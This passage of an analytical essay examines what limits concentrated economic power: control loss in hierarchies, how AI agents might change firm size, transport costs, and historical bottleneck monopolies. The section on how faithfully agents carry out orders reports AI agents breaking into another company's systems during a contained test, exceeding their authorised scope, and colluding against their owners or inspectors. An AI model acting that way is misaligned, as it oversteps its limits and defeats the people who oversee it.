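Economists have disputed the model since the 1970s. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the length of the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn side with Williamson and cite a 1981 paper as a mathematical refutation of Calvo and Wellisz.

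Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also make the stronger claim that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable. In their simulation, a superior asks a subordinate for information, receives a slightly garbled answer, and bases both her next orders and her next questions on it. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed at a random moment within a hundred rounds of decisions. However, control never collapsed in an earlier version, in which the quality of answers fell in proportion to the quality of questions. They thought this unrealistic and made the relationship steeper, citing experiments on memory. Because the collapse depends on that choice, the simulation shows only that it is possible, and they concede that their model proves nothing. But the loop they describe is a real danger for any leader, since someone with a false picture of her organisation will also ask the wrong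 questions.

### Control loss in real organisations

Williamson relied on evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories along a chain. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings and that opinions were sometimes reversed. In one chain, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Later experiments of the same kind had similar results. These chains probably exaggerate how much information is lost in a firm, because Bartlett's subjects had only the latest copy to work from, while a factory manager has the order in writing and can telephone to ask what it means.

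Armies come closer to the conditions of a large organisation, since they train officers to convey the purpose of an order as well as its wording. According to a summary of Shattuck and Woods, in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, subordinate commanders in a simulation matched their senior commander's intent in only 34% of situations. Plans often leave gaps that people on the spot must fill from their understanding of the goal, which is harder than following a clear instruction, so the figure is not an estimate of α for ordinary work. Unlike a sales target or a production quota, an instruction such as "protect the firm's reputation" cannot pass through many levels unchanged.

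Canbäck and colleagues analysed 784 large American manufacturers and found that bureaucratic failure increased with the number of employees. Firms with more insulated management grew more slowly, and those with weaker incentives had lower profits. The evidence that distorted communication, the mechanism in Williamson's model, affected performance was inconclusive. Large firms also had economies of scale that raised their profits, which helps explain why size and performance are not strongly related overall. The study used indirect measures, such as company age and leaders' tenure for insulation, so it is better evidence that size has disadvantages than of what causes them.

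Companies can also reorganise to reduce the losses. Dividing a firm into separate divisions, each responsible for its own results, spares top managers most of the daily detail, and Canbäck and colleagues found some support for the idea that such firms do better. Canbäck wrote in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, around 2002, that no American business at the time of his research had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Amazon now has about 1.5 million employees, so the practical maximum has risen. That is still a tiny part of the world's workforce, and nobody has shown how much control loss, rather than competition, law or a lack of profitable things to do, keeps firms from growing larger.

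### What AI agents might change

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles to a firm's unlimited growth seem intrinsic to human workers and may not apply to AI ones. People talk slowly and know more than they can put into words, while agents can exchange large amounts of information almost instantly. Most people would rather not work, so firms pay for supervision and bonuses, but a developer can, at least in principle, design an agent with no tendency to shirk.

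In Williamson's terms, AI could raise both α and s. It could also shorten the chain of command, because a director could send her full instructions directly to every agent, and each agent could read all of them. Firms already send instructions this way when they email all their staff. Software could check every piece of work instead of a sample, which would make it easy to provide the unpredictable supervision that Calvo and Wellisz had in mind.

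Checking matters because Williamson assumes that nobody repairs a lost part of an instruction. If 10% of the intent is lost at each step and a check restores half of that, the effective α rises from 90% to 95%. In the table above, that is the difference between a medium-sized company and one that could employ everyone on Earth. This gain depends on the checker noticing errors that the worker missed. A copy of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case its check adds little.

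The same similarity could make mistakes larger. When thousands of employees misread an order in different ways, many of their errors offset each other. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent, within a firm or across many firms, may all err in the same direction. They compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall in share prices that wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes.

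AI agents might also give firms more reason to grow. An agent's work produces data that can train better agents, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them. Skills that agents learn in one business may also carry over to others. In Koh's model with Chen and Elliott, the cost of keeping many capabilities in one firm falls while different markets come to value the same capabilities. The economy then switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries, much as central ownership became efficient only above a threshold in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Hadfield and Koh add that these large firms need not have market power, since several of them could compete in every market.

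### Knowledge that ages quickly

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI to break up many large firms. They accept Williamson's mechanism and agree that AI weakens it, but object that he treats the firm's knowledge as fixed. In medicine, law, compliance and software, the best way to do a job changes constantly, and a firm that does everything itself must keep every department's tools and procedures up to date. An outside specialist, such as a legal research company, makes each update once and spreads the cost over hundreds of clients. It can also release the update without testing it against the rest of a large company's systems. Clients benefit too, because they can replace a bad supplier faster than they can reform a bad department.

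AI reduces the cost of using such specialists as well as the cost of managing employees. If a hundred suppliers all had to connect to each other directly, they would need 4,950 links, but if each connects to one shared standard they need only a hundred. The buyer must still check the work, and Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers as

b × k^γ + d × q × k²

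The first term covers tests that can be reused from one task to the next, so γ is below 1 and the term grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second covers results that must agree with each other, and q is the fraction of suppliers whose results must do so. If q stays the same and the number of suppliers doubles, the second term quadruples. Research and marketing usually have a low q, but q is high for a bank's central ledger, where every entry must match, so the ledger is a poor candidate for splitting up.

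They therefore predict that AI will enlarge firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, and shrink them where knowledge changes quickly. They have not tested this on company data, and they founded a firm that builds software for this kind of arrangement. The prediction also depends on outsiders learning faster than insiders. That is plausible for a hospital that buys its AI from someone else, but less so for a company that makes the leading general model, because it could update all its departments by replacing the model they run on.

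Even if large firms did fragment, power would not necessarily disperse. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few massive "orchestrators" to sit between customers and millions of small suppliers, routing the work and verifying the results. Such a company would need few staff and few layers of management, because it would check only whether the output met its standard. It would avoid control loss by giving up direct control of the work, but would still hold power because it controlled the bottleneck between suppliers and customers.

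### How faithfully agents carry out orders

AI might help a few people run a very large organisation, but only if its agents do what their owner wants. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer of an agent to an employer who writes a contract. Neither can list every situation in advance, so an agent may pursue the goal that its training rewarded instead of the one its designer intended. This problem differs from an employee shirking, and may be worse, because the agent never tires of working towards the wrong goal.

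Developers saw such failures repeatedly in 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was meant to be contained, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

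Unlike Bartlett's owl, an agent in these cases can fully understand its task and still ignore the limits on how it may carry it out. This is also control loss under Williamson's definition, because the limits are part of what the superior intended. These incidents do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because developers test them in situations chosen to provoke failures. An agent that breaks rules in a security test may follow them when it processes invoices. Even reliable agents can still fail at long tasks. If each of a hundred steps goes right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time.

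Teams of agents add failures of their own. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the breakdowns they observed into poorly specified roles and systems, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. All three also occur in large offices. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which language models learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain if neither cheats. The same models failed in a game where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different plan. Departments that compete for a shared budget often face the second problem.

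Agents can also cooperate against their owner's wishes. In simulated markets, independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and agents may be able to cheat in ways that people cannot detect. An owner who assigns some agents to inspect others relies on the inspectors not to join in. Remedies exist. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. There are still few tests of how agents behave in groups, so claims that a company of millions of agents would run smoothly, or could not run at all, go beyond the evidence.

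Fidelity also matters to a group that wants to seize power, because the group would need agents that obey it even when it breaks the law. Agents that sometimes exceed their instructions would be poorly suited to this, and the group might automate its workforce before it could control the agents.

### Needing people who can say no

Large projects have always needed many people, which limits their leaders even when communication is perfect. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders must persuade a workforce of that size that the project is good, or at least acceptable. Workers can strike, resign, work slowly or tell a journalist, and soldiers can refuse to fire.

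Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made the same point in an interview with Qureshi in December 2025. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many other people to cooperate, which limits how extreme the plan can be. She also considers the ability to work an unusual asset, because a ruler can lock a worker up but cannot take the ability and use it himself.

A secret is harder to keep when more people work on it. If each person on a project has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, a staff of a thousand has a 63% chance of at least one leak that year, while a staff of twenty has a 2% chance. This assumes that people act independently, which they don't, and most of them may not know enough to object. Many workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb. A leader's need for staff is therefore a restraint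 only when the staff understand what they are part of and believe that others will refuse with them.

AI would also make it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants more employees has to find willing people with the right skills, then fit them into an organisation that becomes hard to manage beyond a certain size. Hadshar expects AI workers to avoid most of this, because their owner can copy them and they should be easier to coordinate, though she accepts that a shortage of computing power could slow the copying. Physical work will still need people until robots can do it.

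### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the effects of AI labour to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Drago and Laine argue that AI labour could have a similar effect on governments, as 80,000 Hours also fears, and on companies, which would not need to invest in people whose work they no longer bought. Citizens would lose the leverage of withholding their labour at the same time as their rulers lost the motive to look after them.

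Norway avoided the damage that oil has done to some other countries. It was already a stable democracy when its oil began to flow, and it has spent much of the money on its citizens. This suggests that strong institutions can survive income that doesn't depend on workers. The comparison with an organisation run by few people is only partial, because oil replaced some of the Norwegian state's tax revenue but not its workforce. The state still needed nurses, police and civil servants, and they could still strike.

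Governments also support people who do no paid work. Pensioners in many countries receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote. But working people pay for pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old, and a society in which almost nobody worked would lack that tie between those who produce and those who receive. People would still have votes, so the disagreement is mainly about the strength of elections.

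Qureshi told Hadshar that she found it hard to see why a democracy would let people lose the vote without a coup, after they had campaigned for decades to win it. Hadshar agreed that countries such as the United States would probably keep their elections. In the future she described, voters would choose between candidates offering increasingly generous state payments, while a small group controlled the AI systems that helped parties select those candidates and shape opinion. Elections would not decide foreign policy or large investments, but people would be getting richer and might not object.

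Hadshar's scenario requires the owners of AI to capture political parties and sources of information as well as the economy, so automation alone would not be enough. It also assumes that ordinary people make poor use of AI, but she says that AI tools might help a majority organise faster than ever. She adds that wages might rise for a time as demand grows for work that machines cannot yet do.

The argument is also weaker while automation is incomplete. If AI replaced nine-tenths of a workforce of 1.5 million, the firm would still depend on 150,000 people, and each of them could do more damage by leaving. An owner could try to select them for loyalty and pay them very well, but that is far easier with 150 people than with 150,000. The limit therefore weakens mostly at the end of automation, when so few people remain that their employer can choose and watch each one.

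### How much cognitive work AI does now

The most dramatic figures come from AI laboratories reporting on their own work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research "intern", but over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

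Independent studies show smaller effects on finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

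AI is evidently much better at writing code than at deciding what to build or judging whether it works. It can therefore take over most of the output of a firm's employees before it takes away their power to refuse, since the people who approve the work can still stop it.

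## Distance, transport costs and delay

Even a group with perfect information and obedient staff would have to deal with distance, because goods cost money to carry and messages take time to arrive. Distance often prevents a faraway factory from controlling a local market, but it is much less of an obstacle to a faraway owner, so sceptics overstate its effect when they conclude that nobody far away can control one.

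### How far one plant can reach

Suppose a distant plant makes a tonne of some product for $80, haulage costs $0.10 per tonne-kilometre, and a plant next to the customer makes the same product for $110. These numbers are illustrative. Delivering the distant plant's tonne over d kilometres brings its cost to 80 + 0.10d, which is below $110 only if d is less than 300. In general,

greatest distance = (local cost − distant cost) / haulage cost per tonne-kilometre

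If haulage costs halved, the distant plant could reach 600 km and serve four times the area, since area grows with the square of the radius. Cutting its production cost from $80 to $50 would have the same effect. Automation can therefore widen a plant's market even if haulage gets no cheaper.

Real haulage costs for cement are higher than in this example. Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Market Power*, estimate that moving cement overland in the United States costs $0.38 per tonne-mile, or about $0.24 per tonne-kilometre. At that rate, haulage cancels out a $30 per tonne advantage in production cost after 79 miles (127 km), and after about 276 miles it costs as much as the cement. In their model, the median overland shipment travels 74 miles, and 84% travel less than 200 miles. A river barge costs a flat $70 or so per tonne in the model, so between two sites on the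 Mississippi a barge is cheaper than a lorry beyond about 185 miles. The median barge shipment travels 523 miles.

Concrete travels even shorter distances, because it must leave the lorry before it hardens. Syverson reports in *Ready-Mixed Concrete* that shipments in the category made up mostly of ready-mixed concrete travel an average of 32 miles, compared with 546 miles for all commodities. A full lorry carries only about $1,000 worth of concrete.

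AI could reduce haulage costs by replacing drivers, but lorries would still burn fuel, which made up 24% of American trucking costs per mile in 2019. Even if automation removed every other cost, the distance a plant could ship its goods would grow only about fourfold. A cement plant could then serve about seventeen times the area, but cheaper haulage would not help with concrete, which sets if the journey takes too long.

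Freight costs protect local producers most when goods are heavy and cheap. A tonne of advanced computer chips is worth millions of dollars, so flying it across an ocean adds little to the price, and software costs almost nothing to send. Distance therefore gives little protection against a dominant seller of the goods AI depends on.

### Distance in world trade

Economists measure the effect of distance on trade with the gravity equation, named by analogy with physics. Larch, Shikher and Yotov (2025), in *Estimating Gravity Equations*, call it the most successful empirical model in economics. Its simplest form is

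X = O × D × T

where X is the value of exports from one country to another, O depends on the exporter (mainly how much it produces), D depends on the importer (mainly how much it spends), and T depends on the pair, including the distance between them. O and D also allow for each country's remoteness from everyone else. Two countries far from the rest of the world trade more with each other than two equally distant countries with many close neighbours.

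The distance elasticity is the percentage change in trade associated with a 1% increase in distance. Published estimates are typically around −1, so doubling the distance roughly halves trade. Trade costs can rise by much less than the distance does and still have this effect. In the standard theory, trade is proportional to t^(−θ), where t is the factor by which trade costs multiply the price and θ measures how readily buyers switch suppliers. If θ is 5, a fairly typical estimate, a 15% rise in t is enough to halve trade.

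Cheaper transport and communication should have weakened the effect of distance on trade, but for years the estimates did not show this. *Time-varying trade cost (terms) and the distance puzzle* attributes this partly to leaving out trade within countries. If long and short journeys fall in cost by the same proportion, a comparison of international journeys alone shows no change. When researchers included domestic trade, they found that the effect of distance had declined. Borchert and Yotov (2016), in *Distance, Globalization, and International Trade*, found that the effect of distance on manufacturing trade fell on average between 1986 and 2006, most steeply for middle-income countries, but stayed the same for a number of poor countries.

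The total cost of trade is much larger than the freight bill. In *Trade Costs* (2004), Anderson and van Wincoop estimated that it equals a tax of about 170% on the cost of production for a typical rich country, a figure they reached by "pushing the data very hard".

| Stage | Added cost | Price of a good that leaves the factory at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, including the cost of time in transit | 21% | $121 |
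| Crossing a border | 44% | $174 |
| Wholesale and retail distribution | 55% | $270 |

Distribution is the largest of these costs, but local manufacturers pay it too, so it gives them little protection from distant competitors. Most of the border cost is not physical. In Anderson and van Wincoop's very rough breakdown, using different currencies adds 14%, tariffs and other trade policies 8%, language 7%, poor information 6% and insecurity 3%.

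These border costs are a problem for the sceptics' argument, which assumes that each further market costs more to control than the last. Someone who ruled many countries could give them one currency and abolish the tariffs between them, so this part of the cost of distance would shrink as the ruler's territory grew. If all the border costs disappeared, the good in the table would cost $188 instead of $270.

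A more recent index from the World Trade Organization (WTO) estimates trade costs by comparing international with domestic trade. According to the WTO, costs fell much faster in low- and middle-income economies than in rich ones between 1995 and 2022, but the least developed countries still face costs about 50% above those of rich countries. Agricultural trade costs were about the same in 2022 as in 1995. In modelled scenarios for the World Trade Report 2025, WTO economists found that AI could make world trade 34–37% larger in 2040 than it would otherwise be, partly by lowering trade costs. The gain depends on how far poorer economies catch up in technology.

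### One owner, many plants

None of these measurements limits how many plants one person can own. A company that wants to sell concrete in Atlanta and Fargo can own a plant in each city instead of driving concrete from one to the other.

Cemex, a Mexican cement and concrete company, had about 300 ready-mixed concrete plants in the United States when Syverson wrote, and in 2007 it paid $14.2 billion for Rinker, an Australian firm with more than 170. Together they had about 10% of American production, but their combined share was much larger in some local markets. The cost of carrying concrete did not prevent one firm from holding these larger shares, but the US Department of Justice used competition law to make the companies sell 39 plants in seven of those markets before it would accept the merger.

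The plants themselves would not have been very expensive either. In 2002 the United States had 5,570 of them, with an average book value of $2.2 million for buildings and equipment, or about $12 billion for the whole industry. Buying the firms would have cost far more, because a buyer also pays for future profits and for relationships with customers. The price of Rinker suggests this, although Rinker also had other businesses. Customer relationships are also a barrier to newcomers. A cement executive once told American regulators that a new entrant would lose money for three to five years while it got to know the local builders. His solution was to buy firms that already knew them.

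Transport costs can even help a monopolist, by protecting it from distant rivals. In Miller and colleagues' model, the supplier that wins a sale can charge roughly what it would cost the next best supplier to make and deliver the product. Suppose the nearest rival to the plant above, which makes a tonne for $110, is 500 km away and makes one for $80. The rival's delivered cost is $130, so the local plant can charge its neighbours almost $130. If one owner buys both plants, the price can rise until customers turn to a third producer, to imports or to another material.

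Cement is expensive to transport, but this did not stop local markets in the United States from becoming more concentrated. Between 1974 and 2019 the number of American cement plants fell from 163 to 89, although their total capacity rose by 20%. New kilns used 25–35% less fuel and were much larger, so fewer plants could meet the demand. Miller and colleagues estimate that the typical buyer's local market went from the equivalent of 4.6 equal-sized firms to 3.5. Sellers' margins over cost rose modestly, but buyers were not obviously worse off. Because the new kilns also reduced costs, the price after inflation hardly changed, from about $102 a tonne in 1974 to $105 in 2019.

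Distance weakens the motive to own everything. A firm with several concrete plants in one city can run them from a single dispatch office and send each order from whichever plant has a free lorry. Syverson reports that the savings from this depend on how much concrete the firm sells in that local market. A plant in another city adds nothing to them, so a firm that expands across the country needs some other reason, such as cheaper finance, better management or the hope of raising prices. The gravity equation also describes foreign investment and mergers, so people tend to own less in distant countries as well as trade less with them, but distance doesn't set a limit on how much they can own.

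### Messages at the speed of light

An owner of plants on every continent has to send instructions to them. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message takes about 0.1 seconds to cover 20,000 km, half the circumference of the Earth. A reply takes another 0.1 seconds, and both take longer in practice because cables do not run straight.

This delay matters in financial trading, where a computer in the same building as the exchange can act before a distant one receives the new price. It also matters when controlling machines. If someone drove a car remotely from the far side of the world at 30 metres per second, the car would travel six metres between its camera recording an obstacle and the command to brake arriving. The usual remedy is to put the controller in the car. Most business decisions, such as whom to hire or where to build, take hours or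 months, so a fifth of a second makes no difference.

Delay would matter more to faster decision-makers. An AI system that made a thousand decisions a second would make 200 while it waited for an answer from the other side of the world, and local conditions might change in that time. The owner could avoid the wait by running a copy of the system at every site. The copies would then act on the centre's general instructions without asking about each case, so control loss would matter more than transmission delay.

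The delay becomes serious between planets. Mars is about 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to get there. A question and its answer take 6 to 45 minutes. An owner on Earth could decide what a mine on Mars should dig, but could not steer its vehicles in real time.

### The East India Company

People have run large organisations with far longer delays. In 1600 a royal charter gave the English East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Its ships took about six months to sail from London to India and had to wait for favourable winds, so the directors often waited well over a year for an answer to a letter. The Company still kept its monopoly of trade with India until 1813, though with interruptions and illegal competitors. By the 1850s it ruled well over 100 million people.

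The directors had little control over what their agents did from day to day. Agents received low salaries and traded within Asia for their own profit, often with the help of the Company's credit and privileges. They also started wars that the directors had not ordered. In 1757 Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and put an ally in his place, months before the news could have reached the directors. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. In this case, disobedient agents enlarged the Company's power.

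The Company held together partly because its agents needed it. It mostly tolerated their private trade in Asia but reserved the main trade with Europe for itself. An agent who lost his post also lost the protection and contacts that made his own trade profitable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the same advantage in modern firms, where headquarters can cut a local manager off from the whole network, while the manager can withhold only his own assets. The directors also required agents to post bonds for good behaviour and the councils governing each settlement to send copies of their records to London. Indian taxes paid for a large army of mostly Indian soldiers, though supplying and keeping such an army over long distances was itself difficult.

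The East India Company owned property and used coercion in India without central direction. Its directors in London chose the governors, ordered cargoes and collected what profits they could, but they could not have told Indian weavers or farmers how to work. An owner of AI agents might not need to let them make private fortunes, since software doesn't need money for a family or an estate. But the agents might still exceed their orders, as Robert Clive did.

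The Company depended on a state-granted monopoly and the protection of the British navy, so it does not prove that any firm could do the same. Its Dutch counterpart, which operated over similar distances, collapsed in the 1790s.

Distance contributed to the English company's decline too. Its agents came home rich while the Company ran short of money, and in 1772 it had to ask the British government for a loan. Parliament used the crisis to begin supervising it, opened trade with India to other British merchants in 1813, and ended its remaining monopoly, on trade with China, in 1833. In 1857 the Company's Indian soldiers began a rebellion, and the following year the British Crown took over its territories. The Company lost India after steamships and the route through Egypt had cut the journey for mail to about six weeks, the fastest it had ever been. Its army was in India, but its charter,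 directors and most of its shareholders were in Britain, where Parliament could abolish its powers by passing a law.

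## Control of bottlenecks

Transport costs and slow construction hold back a firm that wants to expand, but they also protect a firm that already controls a bottleneck. Such a firm can have power over its customers without owning their businesses, because it can raise the price, choose whom to supply or refuse to sell. The value of this power depends on what the customers can do instead and how soon they can do it.

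### What a dominant seller can charge

Suppose one large firm supplies a share s of a market and many small rivals supply the rest. When the large firm raises its price by 1%, it loses sales because buyers buy less and because the rivals produce more. The market elasticity is the percentage by which total purchases fall, and the rivals' supply elasticity is the percentage by which their output rises. Then

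elasticity facing the firm = (market elasticity + (1 − s) × rivals' supply elasticity) / s

For example, suppose the large firm sells 90 of the 100 units in a market, the elasticity of market demand is 1 and the rivals' supply elasticity is 2. If the price rises by 1%, customers buy one unit less and the rivals add 0.2 units to their 10. The large firm loses 1.2 units, or 1.33% of its sales.

The markup is the gap between the price and the cost of producing one more unit. At the most profitable price, the markup's share of the price is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand facing the firm. Here that share is 1/1.33, or 75%. The table shows how it changes with the firm's circumstances.

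| Firm's share | Market elasticity | Rivals' supply elasticity | Markup as share of price | Price if a unit costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 90% | $100 |
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 75% | $40 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 45% | $18 |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 28% | $14 |
| 60% | 1 | 10 | 12% | $11 |

Both elasticities usually grow with time. In the first month of a shortage, rivals are already running their plants at full capacity and buyers cannot redesign their products. After some years, rivals have built new plants and buyers have found other materials. The firm's share then falls too, which weakens the firm further, as the last row shows.

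A large market share alone is therefore weak evidence of market power. The economist John Mayo and his co-authors applied this model to AT&T's long-distance telephone business after the American telephone monopoly was broken up in 1984. They concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power, although it was still the largest carrier. Because regulation still affected AT&T's prices, they could not measure its market power directly and had to infer it from estimates of demand and of rivals' ability to expand.

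The formula also assumes that the seller wants profit. A government or group that wants obedience may withhold the input altogether and accept the lost sales. The elasticities still matter, because they determine how long the victims must go without the input.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 10% of America's oil in 1870 and about 90% by 1880. It owned hardly any wells then. Thousands of drillers produced the crude, and nearly all had to sell it to Standard because it controlled the refineries and much of the transport between the wells and the customers.

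Railways helped Standard Oil come to dominate refining. Standard could promise a railway large, regular shipments, which let the railway run full trains, and in return it received rebates on the published rates. Under the boldest of these arrangements, the South Improvement Company of 1872, the railways would also have paid Standard and its allies a fee on every barrel their competitors shipped. Drillers refused to sell to the scheme's members, and Pennsylvania cancelled the company's charter before it had carried any oil. But within a few weeks that winter, Rockefeller had bought out 22 of his 26 rivals in Cleveland, some of whom expected the scheme to ruin them.

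In less than ten years, drillers had a way around the railways, a pipeline across the Allegheny mountains that opened in 1879. Standard built longer pipelines of its own and in 1883 agreed with the new pipeline's company to divide the traffic, keeping almost nine-tenths of it.

Standard Oil had less success with new oilfields. After drillers struck oil at Spindletop in Texas in 1901, companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew in a state whose officials were hostile to Standard. Electric light was replacing kerosene, Standard's main product, and growing demand for petrol gave other refiners a chance to expand. By 1911 Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 64%. If the elasticity of market demand were 1 and that of rivals' supply were 2, that decline would halve the most profitable markup from 75% to 37% of the price.

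In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard to split into 34 companies. Their combined market share continued to fall and was roughly half by about 1920. The decline had begun before the court acted, as people who think markets dissolve monopolies by themselves often point out, but it took thirty years. The break-up did not change who owned the business at first, since each shareholder received stock in all the successor companies, and Rockefeller became richer as their share prices rose.

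Standard extended its control along its supply chain, into pipelines, tank cars and local sales. Two of its leading men, Henry Rogers and William Rockefeller, had less success outside oil. In 1899 they helped to create Amalgamated Copper, which tried to hold up the world price of copper. Mines elsewhere kept producing, and the price collapsed in 1901.

### The Hunt brothers' silver

Cornering a market takes much less control than Standard Oil had. The buyer needs only enough of a commodity's available supply to dictate its price for a time. Futures markets make this possible because traders there often sell metal for later delivery without owning any. If one buyer holds most of the deliverable metal and demands delivery on his contracts, the sellers must buy metal from him at whatever price he names.

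Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oil billionaire, bought silver on this scale in 1979 with Saudi partners. They accumulated roughly 100 million ounces of bullion and held futures contracts for more. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to about $50 in January 1980.

Mines could do little to increase supply as the price rose, since most silver is a by-product of copper, lead and zinc. But much of the world's silver was in cutlery, coins and old photographic film. When the price went from $6 to $40 an ounce, people queued to sell their teaspoons for melting. The rivals' supply elasticity, which had been small at the old price, became large within weeks without any new mines.

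The commodity exchanges acted even faster. In January 1980 the Commodity Exchange in New York first limited the size of positions and then allowed only trades that reduced them, which left no new buyers to support the price. The Hunts had borrowed heavily against their silver, and when the price fell they could not meet their brokers' demands for cash. On 27 March silver dropped below $11 an ounce. To prevent a wider panic, a group of banks lent the family's businesses $1.1 billion, secured partly by Hunt oil properties. In 1988 a jury found the brothers liable for manipulating the market.

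The Hunts' silver corner lasted a few months, and its only effect on other markets was to cause losses. Even if the exchanges had not intervened, the Hunts would eventually have had to sell to make a profit, and their sales would have pushed the price down.

### De Beers

De Beers controlled most of the diamond trade for most of a century. Cecil Rhodes formed the company in 1888 by merging the mines at Kimberley in South Africa, which gave it about 90% of world production. Later discoveries elsewhere threatened its control, so from the 1930s De Beers bought other producers' rough diamonds, including the Soviet Union's from around 1960. It then sold them through a single office in London to approved buyers, who had to accept or refuse the whole box they were offered.

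In the formula's terms, De Beers kept its share high by buying its rivals' supply and storing what the market would not absorb. Its advertising also kept second-hand stones off the market. Since 1947 De Beers has told couples that "a diamond is forever", and a family that would melt a silver teapot is much less willing to sell an engagement ring.

De Beers could also use its stockpile to punish producers that left the arrangement. When Zaire left in 1981, De Beers is widely thought to have sold stones like Zaire's from its own stock. Their price fell sharply, and Zaire returned two years later. This tactic worked poorly against larger producers. Australia's Argyle mine left in 1996, Russian stones leaked into the market throughout the 1990s, and new Canadian mines sold part of their output elsewhere. By the end of the 1990s De Beers was holding close to $5 billion of diamonds, and in 2000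 it stopped trying to support the whole market. Its share of rough sales fell from over 80% in the 1980s to under 40% by about 2012.

American competition law kept De Beers out of the United States for decades, though Americans still bought its diamonds through intermediaries. European regulators later made it stop buying from Alrosa, the main Russian producer. Throughout this time, the company gained little power outside the diamond trade because it didn't control a bottleneck that other producers had to pass through. Factories didn't need gemstones, and General Electric had made synthetic diamonds for industrial use by 1955.

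### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, engine coatings and chips. China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines over 90% and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Two decades ago it made about half of the magnets.

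Many countries have rare earth ore, but the metals are difficult to separate because they are chemically very alike. One mining executive quoted in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) estimated that over 90% of the heavier rare earths are now mined in Myanmar. China's position in this part of the trade resembles Standard Oil's, which depended more on refineries than on wells.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. Its magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier, according to customs data reported in *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026). The IEA found that some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production. In October China announced much wider rules. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence for products in which Chinese rare earths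 made up as little as 0.1% of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures, easing key flashpoint in US-China trade war*).

President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Three weeks after the announcement, he and President Xi agreed to a truce in which China paused the October rules for a year and the United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. An analyst quoted in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* thought Beijing had forced the cut through its control of rare earths and a boycott of American soybeans. *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), by the law firm Clark Hill, explains that the United States also postponed a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Control of an obscure input therefore gave China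 influence over American tariffs and export law, but not ownership of the factories that need the input.

Magnet exports recovered to 5,952 tonnes in December 2025, and in November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. But the pause never covered the April licensing rules. In the eight months after those rules began, China exported 17 tons of yttrium products to the United States, down from 333 tons in the previous eight months, as Telegraph India reported in *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. Two North American buyers had to pause production of the yttrium coatings that keep jet engines from melting, although engine production was not yet affected in February 2026.

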